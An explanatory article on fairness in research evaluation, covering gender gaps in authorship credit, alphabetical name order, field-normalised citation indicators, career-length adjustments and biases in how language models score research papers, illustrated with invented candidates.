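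Women's names appeared in 2.12% of these pairings and men's in 4.23%. Much of that gap arose because women more often held junior posts, which seldom lead to authorship. Among people in the same team with the same job title and similar time on the project, women were still 13.24% less likely to be named on an article and 58.40% less likely to be named on a patent. The 13.24% gap amounts to only about four fewer authorships per thousand pairings. Ross and colleagues found that the gap was wider for more influential articles, with no significant difference for articles with no citations and a gap of about 20% for articles with 25.

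Payroll records show who worked in a team but not what they did for a particular paper, so some of the 13% could reflect real differences in contribution. A survey by the same researchers suggests that such differences don't explain all of it. About 43% of women and 38% of men said they had been left off the author list of a paper they had contributed to. Among those who gave a reason, 49% of the women and 39% of the men thought that others had underestimated their contribution. These are self-reports, however, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists who received the survey replied.

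In *Author Correction*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2023) revised their article's claim that the gap was "significant" for every job title except undergraduates and for 9 of 13 fields. They now say only that the gap "remains" in those groups. The headline figures did not change.

### Joint papers and late surnames

Coauthors may not receive equal credit for joint work. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2021) examines tenure decisions for academic economists. Men had similar chances of tenure whether they wrote alone or with others, but women were less likely to get tenure the more they co-authored, even after accounting for the quality of their work. Two experiments also found bias in how people assign credit for group work.

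The order of names may be part of the explanation. Inside Higher Ed reported that Sarsons ran a parallel analysis of sociologists, who list the lead author first, and found no such penalty for women, though the sample was small. An alphabetical list leaves evaluators to guess who did the work, and they may guess in the man's favour. Fractional counting would give both authors the same share. An LLM judging their contributions from the same list would have to guess, just as a tenure committee does.

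Listing authors alphabetically may also help those with surnames early in the alphabet. *What's in a Surname?* (Einav and Yariv, 2006) found that academics in the 35 leading US economics departments were significantly more likely to have tenure at a top-ten department and to be fellows of the Econometric Society if their surnames came earlier in the alphabet. It found no such pattern for tenure in psychology, where alphabetical order is not the norm.

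Later evidence suggests this effect is small. *The ordering of authors' names in academic publications* notes that it faded as Einav and Yariv widened their sample. The economist Tolga Yuret examined the surnames of about 9,000 full professors at 48 US universities and found a "quite modest" effect, according to Times Higher Education's *End-of-alphabet surnames 'do not harm careers'*. He attributed much of it to national differences in surnames, such as the large number of Russians in physics. But his sample included disciplines that rarely list authors alphabetically, so a modest average could hide a larger effect in economics.

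The convention may also influence who works together. Chan (2015), in *Endogenous selection into single and coauthorships by surname initials*, argues that strong economists with surnames early in the alphabet should have more and better opportunities to co-author, and finds citation patterns that fit this prediction. If that is right, an economist called Zamora might have fewer joint papers to count. Alphabetical order does not seem to affect how often people cite a paper, though, as Wohlrabe and Bornmann found no overall relationship between the two in about 125,000 articles.

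### How a language model can misread position

A formula at least applies the same rule to everyone, whereas an LLM that writes about a candidate has to interpret the author list and can get it wrong. Many reference styles shorten a long list to the first author and "et al.", so if the model receives Zamora's papers in that form, her name will be missing from all ten. The model might write that Adeyemi "led" a study because his name comes first, which is a fair guess in neuroscience but has no basis in economics. It might also miss an equal-contribution note, particularly if it works from a database record that omits the note.

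*Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models*, the study of software that writes profiles from PubMed, shows how such errors can start before the model reads anything. To focus on work that is mainly the researcher's own, the software keeps only papers on which the researcher is among the first three or last three authors. This excludes nobody on a paper with six or fewer authors, but a paper with 20 is left out of the profiles of the 14 people in the middle, who could include a statistician who designed the whole analysis.

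In one version, the software then gives the model a list of subject terms from the remaining papers and tells it to begin a sentence with "This researcher has mainly contributed to". The prompt includes nothing about what the researcher did, so the third author of 20 and the sole author of a paper would get the same wording. The evaluation of this software covered readability, factual accuracy and similarity to profiles that researchers had written themselves, but not how often a profile overstated or understated someone's role.

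Misreading the author order can't affect HexEval's impact score, because the h-index doesn't depend on it. A paper on which Duarte was fourth of six authors would count as much toward her score as an equally cited paper she wrote alone.

### What contribution statements add

CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, is a standard list of 14 roles, such as conceptualisation, data curation, software and writing the original draft. A paper that uses it lists each author's roles. This information would help most in fields that list authors alphabetically, since it could show that Zamora designed a study even though her name comes last.

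The main limitation of CRediT statements is coverage. *Order and disorder* reports that only about 30% of publications in Dimensions had one in 2024, so a system that relied on them would have much less information about older papers and about journals that don't ask for them. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) warns that the statements can also be subjective and that authors can manipulate them, just as they can manipulate the order of names. A senior author with the power to demand authorship can probably also get the statement to list a role for them.

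Some researchers have proposed giving each CRediT role a numerical weight, but the choice of weights could favour one gender. When Ross and colleagues asked scientists about their part in a recent paper, 44% of women and 37% of men reported data curation, while 18% of men and 12% of women reported software. Valuing software far above data curation would therefore tend to raise men's scores, and doing the reverse would tend to raise women's. People not named on the paper would get no credit under either scheme, because a CRediT statement normally covers only its authors.

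## How citations are compared across fields, years and careers

After a system has identified a candidate's papers, it usually counts their citations. Raw counts mislead because citation rates differ greatly between fields. In *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010), Waltman, van Eck and colleagues counted the citations that papers published in 1999 had received by the end of 2008. The average was 28.9 in biochemistry and molecular biology, 12.3 in surgery, 9.4 in economics and 3.4 in mathematics. Ten citations was therefore about three times the average for a mathematics paper but only about a third of the average for a biochemistry paper.

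A paper's age makes a similar difference. The biochemistry papers averaged 3.4 citations by the end of 2000, but the mathematics papers didn't reach that average until 2008.

Some systems don't correct for citation differences between fields, even when they have the data to do so. HexEval retrieves field-weighted figures and percentiles from OpenAlex, but Qu and Lin use them as supporting evidence and leave the h-index uncorrected. If a university used HexEval to compare Duarte, a sociologist, with a biochemist, the result would partly reflect the differences between their fields.

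### Dividing by the field average

The simplest correction divides a paper's citations by the expected number, which is the average for papers from the same field and year, and often of the same type (article, review or letter). A cell biologist's paper with 40 citations, where the average is 50, scores 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. A mathematician's paper with 8 citations, where the average is 4, scores 2.0. The mathematician's paper has done better by the standards of its field, even though the cell biologist's has five times as many citations.

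The mean normalised citation score (MNCS) is the average of these ratios across n papers:

MNCS = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) ÷ n

*Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (Waltman and van Eck, 2018) reports that the same approach is called field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) in Elsevier's products and category normalized citation impact in Clarivate's InCites.

A score of 1 is the average for papers, but the average researcher may well score higher. Suppose a field has only two papers, one with four authors and 12 citations and the other with one author and 4 citations. The average is 8 citations, so the papers score 1.5 and 0.5. Under full counting, where every author gets full credit, the five authors average (4 × 1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 1.3. Waltman and van Eck explain that this inflation occurs because papers with several authors tend to receive more citations and full counting includes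 them several times. The inflation is larger in some fields than in others, and fractional counting removes it. A committee that reads a candidate's score of 1.1 as "above average" could be wrong about how the candidate compares with colleagues.

### When one paper dominates the average

Most papers receive few citations and a few receive a huge number, so a single paper can greatly change an average. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which describes a ranking of universities by citation impact, gives an extreme case. The University of Göttingen ranked second out of 500 universities, with a mean normalized citation score (MNCS) of 2.04. Without one paper that had more than 16,000 citations, it would have scored 1.09 and ranked 219th.

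A single highly cited paper can easily raise a candidate's MNCS, as it can a university's. Suppose two invented chemists, Lena Fischer and Omar Haddad, each have ten papers in a field and year where the average is 10 citations per paper. Fischer has nine papers with 4 citations each and one with 264, while Haddad's papers have 20 each. Fischer's MNCS is 3.0 and Haddad's is 2.0, although nine of her papers are below average and all of his have twice the average.

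Taking logarithms limits the effect of the outlier. The normalised log-transformed citation score (NLCS), from Thelwall (2016), in *Three practical field normalised alternative indicator formulae for research evaluation*, is

NLCS = ln(1 + c) ÷ l

where l is the average of ln(1 + c) for all papers from the same field and year. The 1 is there because zero has no logarithm. Suppose l is 1.8 in this field. Fischer's big paper then scores 5.58 ÷ 1.8 = 3.1, whereas under the simple ratio it scored 26.4. Her average falls to 1.11, and Haddad's is 1.69.

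Percentiles are the other common solution. A paper's percentile is the share of papers from its field and year that have fewer citations. Percentiles can't exceed 100, so one extremely highly cited paper has little effect on an average. The table uses plausible percentiles for this field: the 43rd for a paper with 4 citations, the 87th for one with 20 and almost the 100th for one with 264.

| Measure | Fischer | Haddad |
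|---|---|---|
| MNCS | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Average NLCS | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Average percentile | 49 | 87 |
| Papers in the top 10% | 1 | 0 |

Fischer is ahead again in the last row, which counts papers in the top 10%. This is a popular way to use percentiles, and it kept Göttingen's outlier from distorting the Leiden ranking. But all of Haddad's papers fall just short of the threshold, so none of them count. The result for a candidate with only ten papers can depend heavily on where the threshold is.

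Ties are another problem with percentiles. In a field where half of last year's papers have no citations, one citation can move a paper from the bottom to the middle. Waltman and van Eck note that ties usually make it impossible to set a citation threshold that exactly 10% of papers exceed, and that the resulting distortion varies between fields.

Thelwall's method also makes it easy to calculate a margin of error. His formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 for Fischer's average NLCS of 1.11, so we can't tell from her ten papers whether she is above or below the world average of 1. The interval is only approximate for so few papers, but a committee would learn more from it than from the average alone.

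These figures don't settle which chemist is better. A department might reasonably prefer the one who wrote the paper with 264 citations, but it should see all ten papers before choosing, because an average of 3.0 doesn't show that nine of them are below average.

### Which field a paper belongs to

All these measures require someone to decide what counts as a field. Web of Science has about 250 categories and Scopus has over 300, and both mostly assign papers to categories by journal. The Leiden ranking uses software to group individual papers into about 4,000 fields based on their citation links.

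Suppose one of Duarte's articles has 12 citations. If education papers from the same year average 8 citations and sociology papers average 12, the same article scores 1.5 if it is classed as education and 1.0 if it is classed as sociology. If its journal is in both categories, a common method is to average the two scores, which gives 1.25.

Waltman and van Eck argue that there is no objectively correct level at which to define a field. Papers in information science get fewer citations than papers in the life sciences, and correcting for that seems fair. Similar differences exist within information science, where papers on scientometrics (the statistical study of research) get more citations than papers on library science. Within scientometrics, papers on citation analysis get more than papers on co-authorship analysis. If evaluators correct for every such difference, they eventually compare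 each paper only with itself, and the indicator becomes meaningless. They therefore have to make a value judgement about how narrowly to define a field.

Waltman and van Eck scored the units of a large European university with both the Web of Science categories and the 4,000 smaller fields. The scores of the 13 faculties changed little. The share of top-10% papers changed by more than five percentage points for 14.6% of the 130 research groups, and the MNCS changed by more than 0.5 for 5.4%. Every group had at least 50 papers. Most candidates for a lectureship have far fewer, so the choice of fields would probably affect their scores more.

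Comparing papers with their field's average can also misjudge interdisciplinary work. *Partition-based Field Normalization* (Rons, 2012) looked at three journals that Web of Science placed in both a computer science category and the information and library science category. Over a standard two-year window, papers in the two categories received an average of 1.65 and 1.33 citations, while papers in the three journals averaged 2.66, more than in either category. Under the usual method, an ordinary paper in one of these journals would therefore score about 1.8 instead of 1. Where the overlap gets fewer citations than either category, an ordinary paper would look weak.

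Rons proposes comparing such papers only with others whose journals belong to exactly the same combination of categories. This is more precise, but in this example the comparison group would be just three journals. If those journals get more citations because they publish better work, the correction would hide that.

General journals such as *Nature* and *PLOS ONE* don't fit into a single field, so databases often put them in a "multidisciplinary" category. Analysts usually reassign each paper in these journals to a field individually, often based on its references.

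Weighting each citation avoids the need for field categories. Fields differ in citation rates largely because their papers have reference lists of different lengths, so a citation from a paper with 50 references can count for less than one from a paper with ten. Waltman and van Eck describe several versions of this method, which they call citing-side normalisation. With it, Duarte would not have to choose between education and sociology.

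### The 2010 dispute and very recent papers

MNCS became a standard indicator after a dispute that also exposed one of its weaknesses. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University, which supplies citation data for research evaluations, had been using an older formula:

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The old formula divides total citations by total expected citations, whereas MNCS calculates this ratio for each paper and averages the results. Opthof and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Caveats for the journal and field normalizations in the CWTS ("Leiden") evaluations*, showed the difference with the Leiden group's own four-paper example. The papers have 17, 4, 6 and 8 citations, and their expected numbers are 23.7, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.1. The old formula gives 35 ÷ 34.9 = 1.00, which is average. The individual ratios are 0.72, 1.33, 1.46 and 1.95, which average 1.37. The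 old formula gives a lower score because the first paper accounts for two thirds of the expected citations, so its poor result cancels out the three good ones.

Opthof and Leydesdorff then recalculated the score of a real professor at the Amsterdam Academic Medical Center, using journal averages as the expected numbers. The old method gave 0.71, significantly below the world average by the standards they attributed to the evaluation. Their method gave 0.91, which was not significantly different from the average.

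The Leiden group replied in *Rivals for the crown* (van Raan, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2010). They rejected most of the criticism, including an argument that the old formula broke the rules of arithmetic by adding before dividing. But they accepted that the formula gave unjustified extra weight to papers from fields with high citation rates, and said they would switch to the average of ratios.

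They also showed how the new formula could go wrong. One researcher at the same medical centre, with 53 papers and 349 citations, scored 0.78 under the old formula and 1.28 under the new one. Most of the difference came from three papers published in 2006, the year the count ended. These papers had ten citations between them, but their expected citation counts were so small that they scored more than 8 on average, enough to add about 0.45 to an average over 53 papers. When the group counted citations for two more years, many of the strange results disappeared.

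The old formula undervalued work in fields with low citation rates, while the new one can make a record look outstanding because of a few early citations. Waltman and colleagues suggest leaving out papers less than a year old, because early counts predict later ones poorly. For the mathematics papers from 1999, the correlation between citations at the end of 2000 and at the end of 2008 was only 0.59, compared with 0.79 in biochemistry.

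For someone three years past a PhD, though, the newest papers may be half the record. Percentiles help here because they can't reach 8 times the average. *Percentile in Percentile* (Ipeirotis and Tian, 2021), since updated with data from October 2026, found that a paper's percentile one year after publication correlated at 0.72 with its percentile after ten years. The correlation after three years was 0.91, but only 0.79 in history. The percentile of a three-year-old medicine paper is therefore fairly reliable, but a committee would do better to read a one-year-old history paper than to rely on its percentile.

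### Topics within a field

Citation rates vary by topic and method as well as by field. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, cite evidence that women are more likely than men in the same field to study topics related to people, use qualitative methods and aim for social progress. If such papers are cited less than others in the field, women will have lower normalised scores even if nobody takes an author's gender into account.

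Suppose half the papers in a field are qualitative and average 6 citations, and half are quantitative and average 14. The field average is 10, so qualitative papers score 0.6 on average and quantitative papers score 1.4. Men and women write equal numbers of papers, but 70% of the women's papers are qualitative, compared with 30% of the men's. The women's average score is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.84, and the men's is 1.16, even though men's and women's papers that use the same method have the same average score.

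Treating the two methods as separate fields would close this gap. Whether an evaluator should do so depends on why qualitative papers get fewer citations. If the reason is that fewer researchers use qualitative methods or that their reference lists are shorter, the lower score has nothing to do with quality. If qualitative papers have less influence on other research, some evaluators would want the score to reflect that. It is difficult to tell from the data which explanation is right. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a topic narrow enough to rule out differences in subject or method usually has too few papers to detect a small gender difference.

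Regional topics could have the same problem. Duarte's study of Portuguese schools has fewer potential readers than a study of American schools, and the database leaves out some of the Portuguese journals most likely to cite it. Her expected number of citations is based on education research worldwide, so the calculation treats her smaller audience as lower impact.

### Replacing REF grades with citations

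Thelwall and colleagues carried out the best test of how normalised citations affect different groups. They had access to 148,977 provisional REF grades for journal articles, which are normally confidential. They removed ungraded articles, matched the rest to Scopus and kept only articles from 2014–17, so that each had at least three full years to collect citations. That left 73,612 articles in 34 subject areas.

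They then replaced the reviewers' grades with citation-based ones. In each subject, they ranked the articles by NLCS and gave the top articles 4\*, the next group 3\* and so on, keeping the number of articles at each grade the same. They broke ties at random. They repeated this with the average NLCS of each article's journal, and checked who gained and who lost.

**Gender.** Women gained slightly from the switch to citations or journal averages. The comparison used first authors, inferring gender from first names that belong to one gender at least 90% of the time. Women's articles fared better than men's after the switch to citations in 26 of the 34 subjects, and after the switch to journal averages in 25. This pattern is unlikely to be chance, but the effect was too small to be clear in most individual subjects. Among broader groups, the gain from article citations was statistically significant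 in the social sciences, and the gain from journal averages was significant in the physical sciences and engineering.

This result could mean that citations slightly overstate the quality of women's articles, or that the REF reviewers slightly undervalued them. The study can't show which, because it has no third measure of quality. It does suggest that, at least in the UK, a university that replaced expert grades with NLCS would be unlikely to disadvantage women further.

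The switch had its largest effect on departments. In almost every subject, departments that reviewers had graded highly lost from it and those graded low gained. The one exception applied only to article citations. It is chemistry in the abstract, but the subject number in the results is the one for physics.

Much of this is probably a statistical effect. When a less accurate measure is used, any mistake lowers the average of a department whose articles all have 4\* and raises the average of one whose articles all have 1\*. Thelwall and colleagues add that breaking ties at random may account for some of the levelling. The same reasoning applies to individuals, although the study didn't test them. A candidate whose papers are all excellent has the most to lose when a committee relies on citations instead of reading the papers.

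Interdisciplinarity had no clear overall effect. Interdisciplinary articles gained from article citations in 20 of the 34 subjects and from journal averages in 21, which could be chance. They gained noticeably in economics and law, but there were only 25 such articles in economics and 59 in law. Universities and panels also applied the "interdisciplinary" label inconsistently.

The comparison assumes that the reviewers' grades are a sensible standard. It also covers articles that universities submitted for assessment, which are probably better than the average paper on a candidate's CV.

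Normalised citations are also more useful in some subjects than in others. Thelwall and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2014 REF in which FWCI had a correlation of about 0.6 with reviewers' grades in clinical medicine and physics, but zero or slightly below in classics, English, theology, and music and performing arts. A classicist's FWCI of 2.0 is therefore almost no guide to how experts would rate the work.

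### Career length

Field normalisation adjusts for a paper's age but not for the length of its author's career. This matters most for the h-index, which can never fall and keeps rising as old papers collect citations, even after someone stops working. Average h-indices at the same career stage have also risen over time. Ipeirotis and Tian found that researchers who published their first paper in 1960 had an average h-index of 4.4 ten years later, compared with 6.2 for those who started in 2010.

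The usual way to adjust for career length is to use academic age, the number of years since a person's first publication. One simple method divides the h-index by academic age. Academic age is easy to compute from a database, but it depends on finding the right first paper. Someone who co-authored a paper as an undergraduate and then spent five years in industry has an early start date but few publications from those years.

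A split profile can also make a career look too short. Ipeirotis and Tian compared the Google Scholar profiles of 14,511 researchers with the same researchers' automatically generated records in another database, Semantic Scholar. They found that 47% of the researchers had a later start date in Semantic Scholar.

Their own method, Percentile in Percentile (PiP), compares people who started in the same year. It has three steps:

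1. Give each paper a percentile among all papers published in the same year.
2. Choose a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, and count the candidate's papers at or above it. The candidate's standing is the share of peers who have fewer. Peers are researchers whose first paper appeared in the same year as the candidate's.
3. Repeat this for every threshold from the 50th percentile up, and average the standings.

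In symbols, if g(θ) is the standing at threshold θ, the score is

PiP = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ g(θ) dθ, from θ = τ to 1

where τ is the cut-off, normally 0.5. A typical researcher who started in 1995 had seven papers ten years later, two of them in the top 10%. Of that researcher's peers, 63% had fewer than two papers in the top 10%, so the standing there was 0.63. It was 0.28 at the 75th percentile and zero at the 97.5th, and the average was 0.37. A PiP of 0.37 is near the middle for researchers at that stage, because ties don't count as wins.

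PiP identifies promising researchers somewhat better than the h-index does. Ipeirotis and Tian compared pairs of researchers ten years into their careers, only one of whom published a top-1% paper in the next decade. PiP ranked that researcher higher in 77% of pairs, and the h-index did so in 72%. PiP also predicted later academy memberships and prizes better among researchers in general, but its advantage was small (65% against 64%) in a group made up mostly of university faculty, which is much closer to a typical shortlist.

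The standard version of PiP compares papers from all fields together, which would put Duarte at a disadvantage. Under it, 1.4% of education researchers reached the top 10% of their cohort, compared with 14.7% of physicists. A version that compares researchers within their main field placed between 6.9% and 11.6% of each field in the top 10%, and Ipeirotis and Tian recommend it for comparisons across fields. PiP also leaves out anyone without three papers that have at least three citations each. Among researchers who had published three papers, this rule excluded 43% at ten years into their careers.

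### Parental leave and part-time work

Academic age counts every calendar year as a year of research. A publication database has no record of parental leave, illness or part-time contracts, so software that relies on that data can't adjust for them. PiP has the same limitation. Ipeirotis and Tian acknowledge that it compares people who start late or interrupt their careers with a cohort whose careers followed a different course.

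Suppose Duarte published her first paper, as Rocha, in 2012, and her first as Duarte in 2015. The university assesses her in 2026.

| Record | Years | h-index | h-index per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte profile only | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
| With the Rocha papers | 14 | 10 | 0.71 |
| With the Rocha papers, minus two years of leave | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |

Restoring her missing papers slightly lowers her score, because it also adds three years to her counted career. The correction helps her only when the university subtracts her leave. Anyone who corrects a candidate's publication record should therefore check whether the correction changes the career start date.

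Part-time work needs a similar adjustment. Someone who worked half-time for six of the past 12 years has worked the equivalent of nine full-time years. If their h-index is 9, that is 0.75 per calendar year but 1.0 per full-time year.

These corrections are rough. A researcher's earlier papers continue to appear and collect citations during leave, and the gap in publications may come a year or two after the return. The h-index also doesn't grow by the same amount each year. With PiP, a university could instead compare Duarte with people who started in 2014. Since each paper's percentile already accounts for its age, this would allow for the two years without favouring her older papers. Ipeirotis and Tian did not test this adjustment, and it would work only if the university asked candidates about leave and gave the answer to whoever calculates the scores.

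### Unequal citation within a field

Field normalisation does not correct unfair differences in who gets cited within a field. Suppose two equally good papers appear in a field where the average is 10 citations. One has 12 because its author is well known, and the other has 8. Dividing both counts by the average gives scores of 1.2 and 0.8, so the first is still 50% ahead. Logarithms narrow the gap and percentiles may too, but neither reverses the order.

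It is not clear how far gender affects citation in this way. Men might prefer to cite men, or might cite their friends, who are more often men. Yet *Female citation impact superiority 1996-2018 in six out of seven English-speaking nations* (2019) found that women had a higher average NLCS than men in six of the countries, though Thelwall and colleagues call the advantage small. Women could do slightly better on the average paper and still be scarce among the top-cited scientists, where Ioannidis and colleagues reported a large male majority. That ranking adds up citations over whole careers, and women's careers are shorter on average. An average NLCS describes a typical paper and gives little weight to a few very highly cited ones.

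Reputation may matter more than gender, since well-known researchers attract more citations for comparable work. When Ipeirotis and Tian removed self-citations, which were 8.1% of the total, PiP still predicted later work better than the h-index did. They accept that this doesn't rule out the wider effect of reputation. Separating reputation from quality would require papers that became more or less visible for reasons unrelated to their quality.

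## How language models score research papers

Normalised citation counts are little help in judging a paper published last year, or most work in classics. An LLM can score both kinds of work because it needs only the text, but its scores can still be biased towards some candidates. Some biases come from a paper's topic and wording, so they affect the score even when the model has no information about the author. Others appear only when the model is given the author's name, university or CV.

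### From abstract to score

Much of the research on LLM scoring comes from Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his colleagues. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, follows the usual procedure:

1. The researcher gives the model the REF's guidance for reviewers, which defines quality as originality, significance and rigour and explains the scale from 1\* to 4\*.
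2. The researcher adds an article's title and abstract and asks for a score, allowing fractions.
3. The model writes a short report and a score for each of the three qualities, then an overall report and an overall score.
4. The researcher repeats the request, usually five times in all, and averages the overall scores.

Averaging several runs helps because the same request can produce different scores. Suppose one article gets 3\* five times, and another gets 3\* three times and 4\* twice. A single run would probably give both 3\*, but their averages are 3.0 and 3.4. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that this variation indicates how confident the model is.

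The scores agree best with experts when the model sees only the title and abstract. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* infers from this that ChatGPT guesses a suitable score rather than really evaluating the research. The guesses can still be useful, as citation counts are, if they tend to match expert judgement. But nobody can check a proof or a statistical analysis from an abstract, so a committee shouldn't treat the model's report on a paper's rigour as a review of its methods.

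Raw scores are hard to interpret partly because some models give higher scores than others. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether a leading economics journal should publish each of 1,220 papers, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The average score was 3.69 from GPT-4o mini and 5.72 from LLaMA 3.3 70B, which means LLaMA would have accepted almost all the papers with few or no changes.

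The order of the scores is more stable than the scores themselves. In Thelwall's study of health and life science articles, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave an average of 2.46 when it read abstracts, and Google's Gemma 3 27B gave 2.94 when it read full texts. Yet the two sets of average scores for the 15 journals had a correlation of 0.93. A score of 3.05 would be well above average in the first set but only slightly above it in the second. A paper's rank is therefore useful only among papers that the same model scored in the same way.

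### How well the scores agree with experts

Researchers compare LLM scores with the average REF grade of the department that submitted each article, which they call a departmental proxy. They use this average because the REF destroyed the grades of individual articles after the 2021 exercise but published how many outputs from each department received each grade.

A department's average score is a crude proxy for the score of each article. If one department's four articles received 4\*, 4\*, 3\* and 1\*, and another's received 3\*, 3\*, 2\* and 2\*, each article counts as 3.0 in the first department and 2.5 in the second. The 1\* article therefore ranks above both of the second department's 3\* articles. Errors like this usually make the agreement between the LLM and the experts look weaker than it is.

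Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align better than citations*, applied the proxy to 107,212 articles. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with it in 33 of 34 fields, and the correlation was statistically significant in 31. The main exception was physics, where citations worked better. GPT-4o's scores matched the proxy more closely than long-term citation rates did in 21 fields, and more closely than short-term rates did in 26. Scores from GPT-5 mini, the newest model compared, matched it more closely overall than GPT-4o's did.

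The agreement varies greatly by field. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall, 2024), an early test of GPT-4o mini on up to 200 articles per field, reported correlations of 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. The exact figures are out of date, but the variation is a good reason to check the evidence for a candidate's field before using a score.

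The departmental averages are public, so a model could have learned them in training. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, think this unlikely, because connecting an article with its department's grades requires combining two spreadsheets. They also note that departments submit their best work, which probably weakens the correlations. Agreement might be better across all the papers on a typical CV, but these tests don't measure that.

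### Men's and women's papers when the names are hidden

*Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared the scores of 89,744 REF articles. Judging by first names, 35,062 had a female first author and 54,682 a male one. ChatGPT received only titles and abstracts. Within each field, Kousha and Thelwall ranked the articles separately by ChatGPT score and by departmental proxy, then converted both ranks to percentiles. An article at the 60th percentile for ChatGPT and the 50th for the proxy had gained ten points.

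Men's articles gained more than women's in 23 of the 34 fields. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields, favouring men in 11 and women in two, clinical medicine and area studies. Most of the differences were small.

The model wasn't given the authors' names, so its scores may reflect something in the text that is more common in men's papers, such as a topic or a method. Kousha and Thelwall tested one possible explanation, the complexity of the prose, because ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to complex abstracts. Women's abstracts were more complex in 20 of the 34 fields, so complexity should have helped women more often than men.

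Papers with one author give a cleaner comparison because nobody else contributed. In the social sciences, neither gender clearly gained more from ChatGPT's scores for these papers. In the arts and humanities, women gained more in nine of ten fields, though none of the differences was significant. The sciences have too few such papers to test. Chemistry, for example, had four by men and none by women.

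The departmental proxy could also create an apparent gender gap where there is no bias. Suppose a department submits two articles, one by a man that reviewers graded 4\* and one by a woman that they graded 3\*. The proxy gives both articles the department's average, 3.5. If ChatGPT ranks the man's article higher, it agrees with the reviewers, but compared with the proxy it appears to favour the man. Checking whether this happened would require the individual grades, which no longer exist.

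Kousha and Thelwall give another reason to doubt the proxy. Thelwall and colleagues, using individual REF grades, had found that women gained slightly from a switch to citations. In the new data, men's articles had slightly higher normalised citation scores in 21 of 34 fields. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that departmental averaging may have reversed the result, but this isn't very convincing because the new citation comparison doesn't use REF grades. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be correct.

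The cause of the gap is therefore unresolved. If ChatGPT undervalued qualitative research and women did more of it, Traag and Waltman would call the result a method bias that produces a gender disparity. If reviewers had also graded the men's articles in these fields higher, the gap might reflect reviewer bias, a real difference in the papers, or both.

### Topics that score high and low

Thelwall's study of topics covers 73,489 articles from 15 large MDPI journals. He divided the articles at the median score and checked which words were more common in the titles and abstracts of one half than the other, correcting for the number of words tested. The table shows some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

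| Word | Share of higher-scoring articles | Share of lower-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |

Differences in quality between journals could explain part of this. The journal *Viruses* had the highest average score, and if it is more selective than the others, articles about viruses would deserve their higher scores. But many of the patterns also appeared within individual journals. The word "genes" was associated with higher scores in four of the 15 journals, and "patients" with lower scores in six.

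Even a score difference within a journal doesn't prove bias, because human experts may agree with it. Thelwall cites an analysis of 122,331 REF articles in which reviewers seemed to give lower grades to education and qualitative research. He says that whether the reviewers were biased is perhaps a philosophical question.

The comparison between models is more conclusive. For each article, Thelwall subtracted Gemma's score from GPT-OSS-120B's and looked for words associated with large or small differences. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma to research on machine learning and randomised trials. If right scores exist, two models that differ systematically by topic can't both be giving them, so at least one must be biased, though the comparison can't show which. Each model also favoured different topics when given the full text instead of the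 abstract, so by the same reasoning its scores must be biased for at least one of those inputs.

The two models agreed on much else, including low scores for questionnaires and hospital studies. They could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are unbiased.

An abstract can also reveal where the research took place. Articles that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia tended to get low scores from GPT-OSS-120B, and those that mentioned China scored relatively higher with it than with Gemma. Duarte's abstracts say that her schools are in Portugal, so removing her name would not hide the country. Nobody has tested how mentioning Portugal affects her scores.

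Thelwall warns that a health department using such scores in hiring might appoint more virus researchers and fewer survey researchers. Human panels have preferences too, but he expects these to vary between experts, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every candidate. Researchers who learned which kinds of research score higher might also change what they study.

### Newer papers, longer abstracts and harder prose

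In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) used GPT-4o mini to score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, once each. They sampled articles published in the same journals in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023, hoping that average quality would stay roughly constant.

Newer articles got higher scores, even though the researchers didn't give the model publication dates. The average score rose in 101 of 104 comparisons between one sampled year and the next, and it was higher in 2023 than in 2003 in every field. A likely reason is that an article that introduced an idea in 2003 can look unoriginal to a model trained on 20 years of later work. The effect on an individual article is small, since year explains 3.6% of the variation in scores on average. It would slightly disadvantage a candidate whose best papers are old, whereas citation counts favor older articles.

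Average scores differed more between fields. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had higher averages in every sampled year than any other field had in any year, and veterinary science was at or near the bottom throughout. These averages can't show whether biochemists do better research than veterinary scientists or the model gives biochemistry higher scores for work of the same quality.

Scores also differed between countries, but English-speaking countries had no clear advantage. Articles with a Canadian first author tended to score higher in all 26 fields, and most other large research countries also did well. India was the main exception. Thelwall and Kurt note that India spends relatively little on research, so the difference might reflect resources, bias or both.

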